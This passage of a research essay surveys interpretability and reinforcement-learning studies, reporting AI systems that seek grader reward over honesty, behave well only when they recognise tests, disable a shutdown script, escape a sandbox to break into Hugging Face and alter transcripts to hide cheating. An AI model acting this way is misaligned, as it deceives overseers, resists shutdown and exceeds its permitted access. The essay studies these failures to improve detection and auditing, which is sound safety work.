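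*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. The work comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also took part. They want to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait becomes more common with measurable, comparable quantities, and they verified the framework on several training setups and models. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

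Extending the example shows why. Suppose that before training, 10% of attempts in each environment use a trick that works only there, and 0.1% use reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Both strategies succeed 60% of the time, and all other attempts succeed 50% of the time. If all 50 rounds take place in one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, and the local trick ends up with 99% of attempts. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick gets only five rounds of practice, while reward-seeking gets all 50. Reward-seeking then accounts for 89% of attempts in each environment, and the local trick for 2%. This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may be far from true.

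*Physics of RL* reports a similar result from another toy model. Enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law. The starting point still matters a great deal when variety is limited. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises "rich-get-richer" effects and the properties a model acquires before reinforcement learning begins.

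### Models that side with their grader

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates the two with examples. In one experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles to score highly, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model might instead consider cheating on a coding test, conclude that a grader would notice, and solve the problem honestly. This model would be seeking reward without hacking, and its behaviour would look exactly as intended.

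Ordinary tests therefore can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Telling the model that the two differ is also a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the trick and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs through training. They trained two copies of a model on artificial articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

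Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

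A model that had learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style because the documents drew attention to it, or because it inferred that users like it too. Teaching the model that the two authorities want opposite things makes the second explanation much less likely. Comparing the two copies largely rules out the first, since the documents for both mention the same options.

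Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The gap between any two of those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more likely to follow any preference the documents described. The researchers also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had already trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

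The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and the percentages for broken promises depend partly on the documents. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. So the gap between the copies is better evidence than either percentage alone, but it doesn't show how the same models would behave after safety training.

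This experiment gets further than most behavioural tests because it changes what the model believes and checks whether its actions follow. But it doesn't locate the belief or trace how it affects the answer. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a commenter points to Anthropic's attempt to do so in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal signs that the model expected a grader even when it didn't mention one. Steering the model away from this expectation made some rewarded habits less common, mostly those of style and presentation. Anthropic couldn't find the expectation with sparse autoencoders, possibly because it combines several concepts.

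## Does an explanation have to be understood by people?

A correct explanation of a large network might be too long for anyone to read. The researchers who traced circuits, named features and described neurons all wanted accounts that a person could follow, so they left out whatever would not fit in one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, is trying to develop explanations that people don't need to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations in a formal language that could be as large and as hard to understand as the network itself. A computer program would use such an explanation to answer questions about the network, such as how often it will do something catastrophic.

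### The presumption of independence

The program's answers would be estimates. A compact proof would be more certain, but it often guarantees very little. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from heuristic arguments, a weaker kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities, as if they were independent. If somebody later finds a connection, we revise the estimate.

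For example, a random whole number *x* up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, and so is *x* + 2. If we treat these as independent, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)², and the known connections between them raise this by only about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, until we notice that one of them is always even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only such pair of primes.

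We can reason similarly from a network's weights. Suppose a small network has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its loss is the square of its output, and we want to find the average loss without running the network.

1. The two hidden neurons receive *z₁* = 0.6*x₁* + 0.8*x₂* and *z₂* = −0.6*x₁* − 0.8*x₂*. Each has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
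2. ReLU turns the negative half of each bell curve into zero. The resulting activations have mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and variance ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34.
3. The output is the sum of the two activations, so its mean is 0.80. If they are independent, its variance is 0.68.
4. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The estimated loss is therefore 0.64 + 0.68 = 1.32.

This estimate is too high because the two activations are not independent. The weights show that *z₂* is always −*z₁*, so the neurons are never active together and the product of their activations is always 0. If the activations were independent, their product would average 0.40² ≈ 0.16, so their covariance is 0 − 0.16 = −0.16. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the variance of the output falls from 0.68 to 0.36, and the estimated loss becomes 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. This is exactly right,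 because the output is the absolute value of *z₁*, and the average of *z₁*² is 1. A tester would have to run the network on about 20,000 random inputs to estimate the loss with a typical error of 0.01.

In a deeper network, a program can repeat these steps one layer at a time. It can track the covariance of every pair of neurons and, for greater accuracy, interactions among three or more. Christiano and colleagues call this cumulant propagation. An explanation could be a list of the correlations that matter, so that the program wouldn't have to compute the others.

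### Competing with random sampling

Any guess counts as an estimate, so ARC judges estimates by comparing them with random sampling. The average of N random runs has a squared error of about 1/N times the variance of the output, however complicated the network is. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that is not much larger than the network and lets a program do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. The program must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

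The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Michael Winer of ARC describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 of the 2²⁰ possible input combinations, and it outputs 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 outputs it has seen, and raise its estimate from 0 to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. ARC expects that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, which the estimator could use to correct this seemingly absurd estimate. The rule is meant for networks that might behave well only when they are being tested.

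Understanding the structure should help most with rare failures. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each met by one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate the chance of all three as 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

### Results so far

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on language models with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random text in eight styles and estimated how often its top prediction would be a particular unlikely token. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the token.

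One method split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,000 real vectors into four billion artificial ones. The method worked better than plain sampling, but importance sampling worked better still. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias introduced by the search.

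Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output whose probability we want to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible. But if we treat the output bits as independent coin tosses, we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

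The method that recombines activations also has a weakness, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with *x*² but completely determines it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method mostly overestimates rare events. They proposed a less biased alternative, but noted that overestimates may be preferable when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

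Both of these methods still require running the model to collect activations. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the weights. It uses cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output, and was tested on networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked interactions among up to four neurons did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

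This is strong evidence that weights can be a better guide than samples, but only for untrained networks. Training creates correlations that random weights almost never contain, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key open challenge.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows how hard trained networks are even when they are tiny. It is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

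| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest of these networks, ARC's researchers worked out the error rate with a handful of operations. They also added up the coincidences their explanation relied on, measured in bits. A check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and finding two numbers equal to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. The total was about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

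In the network with 432 weights, the researchers found several neurons that compute the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular number is left out. These values are useful for the task. For the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 5 and 9, so the second number is the largest and 5 is the second largest. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would consider a method that did as well as sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

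Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. Christiano gives this less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. AlgZoo gives reason for caution about the second bet, because training produced the 432 weights easily and the explanation is still missing.

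### What an unreadable explanation could do

If the programme succeeded, developers could estimate the probability of a failure that had never happened in any test. They could also train a network to lower that estimate, which could teach it to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training examples. Ordinary training can't do this. As a first step, Wu and colleagues trained one small network to imitate another using estimates alone. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

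The estimate would cover only failures that somebody had defined. ARC's plan includes a "catastrophe detector", which could be a team of language models that checks each output for signs of catastrophe. A network that was smarter than its detector might produce catastrophic outputs that the detector missed, and the estimated probability would then be wrong however accurately the program modelled the network.

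A second use would be to flag an output that looks good but arises for an unusual reason. A coding model normally passes its tests by writing correct code. If it passed once by altering the tests, its score would be the same but the mechanism would be different. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

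An estimate would not give anyone much insight. If a program estimates that a network will fail once in ten million runs, the user knows how often to expect a failure but not what to build differently. In AlgZoo, the researchers' partial account of the 432-weight network did not meet ARC's standard, but it helped them design a larger network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, that is right 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues met the standard for the random networks but learned no design principle, because those networks have none.

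### When another AI does the explaining

Nobody could write an explanation with billions of entries by hand, so a machine would have to find it. Language models already write shorter ones, such as the neuron descriptions that AI agents produced for Goodfire. People who rely on either kind need to know that the explanation is true of the network, and that the program using it works and answers the right question. They can judge the question themselves and test the program on networks whose behaviour is easy to measure, but they can't read the explanation line by line.

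This would matter less if the explanation were a proof. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so the author doesn't have to be honest. Heuristic arguments lack this protection, because a selection of true statements can be misleading. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron to the small network above, as an exact copy of the first, and the output now adds up all three. The true average loss is 2.50:

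| Correlations the explainer mentions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45 |
| The second neuron is never active with the first or third | 1.82 |
| The same, and the third neuron copies the first | 2.50 |

An explainer trying to make the network look good could stop at the second row. Its claims would all be true, but the estimate would be much worse than with no explanation at all. A rival explainer could add what the first left out, since the estimators that Christiano and colleagues have in mind would accept arguments from several sources. A careful program could also infer the missing correlation from the other two, but Christiano and colleagues did not know an efficient way to fill such gaps when the interactions involve many quantities.

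ARC does not require the program to be able to verify an explanation. In its preferred design, an algorithm watches the network's training and builds the explanation as structure appears in the weights. Part of the reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of how training produced the weights might still explain them. The explanation could then contain facts that nobody could efficiently check from the weights alone. Instead of checking them, ARC would rely on a mathematical guarantee that the method is accurate on average over the randomness of training. Making explanations verifiable could multiply the computing allowance by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect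 to be feasible.

That guarantee would cover an algorithm that people had designed and analysed, but not a language model asked for an explanation. If such a model's errors are not deceptive, people can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample of its claims. But a model that had learned to get high scores from graders might be accurate where it predicted a check and unreliable or deceptive elsewhere. Users would then have to judge the explainer by its behaviour, which is the problem they wanted to solve for the original network.

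In 2026 ARC opened a contest for better estimates of networks with eight hidden layers, where its own methods break down, and allowed entries written by language models. It warned that an entry could falsify the stored count of how much computing it had used. ARC was also unsure whether it would learn anything general from a strong entry written mostly by a language model.

People can sometimes use an AI's work without following its reasoning, by testing the results. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found a way to reduce deception in a model. The method outperformed experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Such tests can show that a fix works under the conditions tried, but an explanation is most valuable for conditions that nobody can test.

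An explainer that people don't trust can still help them find faults. They can check its claim that a certain input makes the network fail with a single run, but they have no comparable check for a claim that no input does, so its warnings are much more useful than its reassurances. But Christiano expects that at some point people may be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI system points it out, and so couldn't tell a real threat from a false alarm. He also doubts that people will always be able to understand AI-written solutions in new fields quickly enough to trust them.

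### Is it understanding if nobody understands it?

Wentworth's criterion for a gears-level model requires claims about a network's internals that we could refute by looking inside. It doesn't require that people understand them. "These two neurons are never active together" meets the criterion whether a person or a program uses it. ARC describes its aim as a full, algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. A program could also take Valentine's third test. We could delete a weight and check whether the program can recover it from the explanation and the remaining weights.

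On the other hand, Bushnaq wanted to know how a machine can talk, and a file that only another machine can read would not answer that question. Someone who queries the file gets a number back, which gives them a behavioural model of the network and a second black box to trust. ARC partly concedes this in *AlgZoo*, where it calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

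The file would be a real explanation of the network, and it could predict known kinds of failure better than any explanation a person could hold in mind. But its users would not understand the network unless they could also ask for the reasons behind a particular answer and get ones short enough to follow. Understanding matters in practice because people often don't know in advance what to ask. For example, the Google DeepMind team found the flaw in its harmful-request data by reading a feature for question marks, and accurate error rates alone would not have alerted anyone to it.

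## Is partial understanding enough in practice?

Partial understanding is enough for many purposes. Developers can detect a known problem, steer a model and often find the cause of an incident without a full account of how the model works, and sometimes without looking inside it at all. To predict what a model will do in new conditions, they need to know the mechanism behind the behaviour in question, but not the rest of the network. To rule out a hidden goal, they would need something close to a complete explanation, which nobody has. Two leading interpretability teams have turned from complete explanation to more immediate problems.

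### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the company's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem, such as models that behave differently when tested, and looks for a measurable task on a current model as a proxy for it. It then tries the simplest methods first.

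The ambitious work had made less progress than the team had hoped. Dictionaries of features still reconstructed activations imperfectly, with no sign that the errors would go away, and self-repair made ablations hard to interpret. An attribution graph explains a single token, but modern models do much of their work over long chains of reasoning and tool use, choosing each token partly at random. Models had also begun to cheat, deceive and recognise tests, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of waiting for future systems.

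The team also drew on its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, admits that he learned little in the first half of that year. The researchers were getting the autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for anyone using them. They learned more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The features were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools such as probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

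Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, partly for different reasons. Developers often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed to be explained.

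Google DeepMind recommends reading a model's written reasoning as one of the first things to try, while Anthropic is preparing for that reasoning to become less informative. Both can be right, since an easy method is worth trying first even if it is getting worse. But a team that relied on it alone might not notice when it stopped working.

### Problems that already have a name

If developers know what they are looking for and have examples of it, they can train a probe to recognise it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it quickly enough to monitor models as they run. Developers can use these probes without knowing the mechanism that produces the reward hacking.

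However, a probe can fail on cases that differ from the examples it was trained on. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss subtler deception. A detector therefore needs testing on new kinds of cases, but these tests can be behavioural.

The neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested as detectors are useful when a problem has a name but nobody has collected examples of it. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose them using the passages that activate them most strongly, automated descriptions of them, and the words that their outputs promote. Trained classifiers usually did better, so a developer could start with neurons when a new problem appears and switch to a classifier once there are enough examples to train one.

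Steering also works with very little understanding. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved as ethically as possible when it recognised one. Lindsey's team recorded its activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on another such as "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

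new activation = activation − strength × (activation on the "test" prompt − activation on the "real user" prompt).

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind uses this as its main example of useful interpretability, because a vector from one pair of prompts was enough and sparse autoencoders did no better.

A partial account was enough to show that the 0% was wrong, but it doesn't establish that 8% is the right figure. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the model misbehaved because it no longer suspected a test. Several other vectors stopped it from mentioning tests but did not bring out the misbehaviour. Choosing the vector that produces the most misbehaviour would bias the measurement, since the aim is to find out how much there is. Choosing on better grounds would require knowing how the model's suspicion affects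 its decisions.

### Finding the cause of an incident

The cause of a model's strange action is sometimes easy to find without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it solved a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included a request to allow the shutdown.

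The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused. It could not both finish the maths and comply with the shutdown, and sometimes it put the maths first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This explanation doesn't describe the network's parts, so it isn't gears-level. But the experiment could have refuted it, and it was enough to fix the problem.

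Investigators had a much harder task in July 2026, after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what had happened. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

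The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. METR found successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It also could not rerun the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions the model's activations.

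A behavioural method might have been enough to stop this incident. According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. But to find the cause afterwards, investigators depended on records that the agents had tried to alter. Activations would have been a second source of evidence. Henry thinks the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had read it. That may be too optimistic, since Google DeepMind found that current techniques struggle with cases like this one, in which hundreds of agents work together over many steps.

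*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to turn some activations into readable text. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

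Training rewards the two copies only for rebuilding the activation, so a description may also contain false claims. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, objects that the first copy can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Anyone investigating a real incident would have to do the same, and the descriptions would give them good hypotheses but not a finished explanation.

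### Words the model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed an account of a whole model at a much coarser level than features or circuits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, call up when asked and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers compare this set to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a space shared by many of the brain's otherwise separate, specialised processes. The comparison covers only what the representations do, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

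They found the set with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. They compute it as follows:

1. They choose a layer and a token in some text. They then work out how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream at that point would change each number in the final layer's vector, for that token and for every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian.
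2. They average these tables over many tokens in 1,000 prompts, which gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J and pass the result to the model's own final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary:

scores = U × norm(J × *h*).

Here "norm" is the usual normalization, and U is the table the model uses to turn its final vector into scores. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that a vector means the same thing in every layer. Its readouts in earlier layers make little sense.

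The averaging in the second step separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one text. Suppose we push the residual stream slightly in some direction at four places, and record how much the scores of two words change later on (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Change for "fake" | Change for "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar puzzle | 1 | 6 |
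| A question about whether a letter is genuine | 4 | −2 |
| A film review | 2 | −2 |
| A news report | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The J-lens associates the direction with "fake" because the direction promotes that word on average. Judged from the calendar puzzle alone, the direction would seem to stand for "Tuesday".

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout included "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network and just show the next word in the last few layers. In between, only a few words are strongly active at once. The J-space is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions.

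The researchers intervened on the representations of these words because readouts alone would not show that the model uses them. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. In some safety tests, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations of these words sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise had not, much as steering had done with Sonnet 4.5.

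The most impressive experiment tested the prediction that if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement. This shows that those representations were responsible for most of the improvement, rather than some other effect of training the model to talk about honesty.

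The account is gears-level because it makes claims about the network's internals that these experiments could have refuted. But it describes only a small part of the mechanism, and does not explain how the model arrives at "fake" or what later layers do with it. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and because J is an average, the lens may miss an effect that occurs in just one kind of text.

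A single bad measurement can also distort the average. If we add a fifth place to the table, where the same push changes "fake" by −22 and "Tuesday" by 30, the averages become −2.8 and 6, which reverses the readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. It also borrows a less noisy way of computing the tables from another method, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable than either earlier lens at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

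### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They can check the result by asking the model questions about the topic, but its accuracy would fall whether it had lost the facts or merely stopped using them. If it still has the facts, it could reveal them when somebody asks in a way that the developers didn't test.

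Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the methods whose effects carried over best to new questions, the change seemed to work like a backdoor, a response that certain inputs trigger. This shows that a low test score doesn't guarantee the knowledge is gone, and it suggests looking for inputs that don't set off the trigger, though it doesn't identify which questions would bring the facts back.

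Predicting one behaviour requires a mechanism for that behaviour, and the rest of the network can stay unexplained. For example, Gao and colleagues could predict how their weight-sparse model would fail on long Python lists without knowing how it handled anything else. But the mechanism must also operate under the new conditions, and they can be confident of that only if they know what else in the network might take over.

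### Ruling out a hidden goal

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) lists questions that people overseeing an AI model would like to answer, such as whether the model has an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked. This is hard to test from the outside because a model with such an objective might behave perfectly until it had a good opportunity to act on it.

To practise auditing, one team of researchers trains a hidden goal or flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it. In an exercise at Anthropic, several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. On a similar test, AI agents did better with the text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed than without them. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after additional training and found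 that the training reused functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can use what a neuron did before as a clue to what it does now. This comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the problem.

Success in these exercises is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden goal, but much weaker evidence that a model which passes doesn't have one. Suppose 1% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 90% of planted goals and never raises a false alarm. If real goals are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance that a model which passes has a hidden goal is only about 0.1%. But if the audit would find just 20% of real goals, the chance is about 0.8%, barely lower than the 1% before the audit. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because hidden goals that every audit missed would not appear in any statistics.

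A complete explanation would solve this problem, since it would account for every part of the network and leave no room for an unknown goal. Nanda used to hope for something like that. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *Interview: Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds* quotes him as doubting that researchers will ever understand enough of a model's complexities to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

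Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, instead questions whether identifying a model's concepts lets anyone predict its thoughts. For example, J-lens readouts in safety tests have included "leverage" and "manipulation". Those words would fit a model that is planning blackmail, one that has noticed somebody else's plan, or one that is deciding against its own. An overseer who saw them would have good reason to look more closely, but to tell these cases apart, they would need to know how the concepts combine.

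### The case for the ambitious aim

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known case for looking inside models before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Overseers can't rely on outward behaviour to detect deception, because a deceptive model can behave well to hide it. Amodei compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of problems in a model, and set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

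This goal is ambitious, but it doesn't require a full explanation, just as a doctor can use a scan without knowing how every cell works. The scan also has to find only most problems, not all of them. The goal is therefore compatible with the Anthropic team's decision to stop treating full decomposition as its main aim. Meeting it would still leave the hidden-goal question partly open, because the scan could miss a rare and well-concealed objective.

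Cammarata is hopeful about understanding networks directly. He thinks researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed they had to untangle a network before they could study it. If the neurons are already readable, researchers can skip this step and have AI agents run many experiments on neurons and circuits. This would remove one of Google DeepMind's reasons for pessimism, the reconstruction errors of dictionaries. It would help less with the others, because the rest of the network would still compensate when a neuron is removed, and a model would still spread its work over thousands of tokens.

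Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained weight-sparse transformers, also defends the ambitious aim. The circuits in those models are among the better arguments for it, since they led to correct predictions about inputs that nobody had tried. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that because interpretability methods take many more resources than behavioural ones, judging them only by whether they do better on today's tasks will preserve whatever work passes that test, whether or not it produced any understanding. In the online comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries by their expected use, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

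The disagreement is narrower than it appears in these exchanges. Google DeepMind does not want ambitious research to stop, and describes it as one bet among several. It also accepts tasks that measure understanding, as long as an explanation leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests using a single direction in its activations, it should comply when researchers remove that direction. Gao's bracket circuit would pass this kind of test.

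The remaining dispute is about work that has not yet produced such a result. Google DeepMind's researchers try to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. They are uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but think it could be within two to five years, and they especially value work that would be useful by then. A two-week limit is sensible for a team with that priority, and the months they spent improving reconstruction scores show what can happen without one. But if a method can't explain a network until most of the method's parts are in place, it would look like a failure at every earlier check. If ruling out a hidden goal requires a nearly complete explanation, some researchers will have to work on one for much longer than two weeks at a time.
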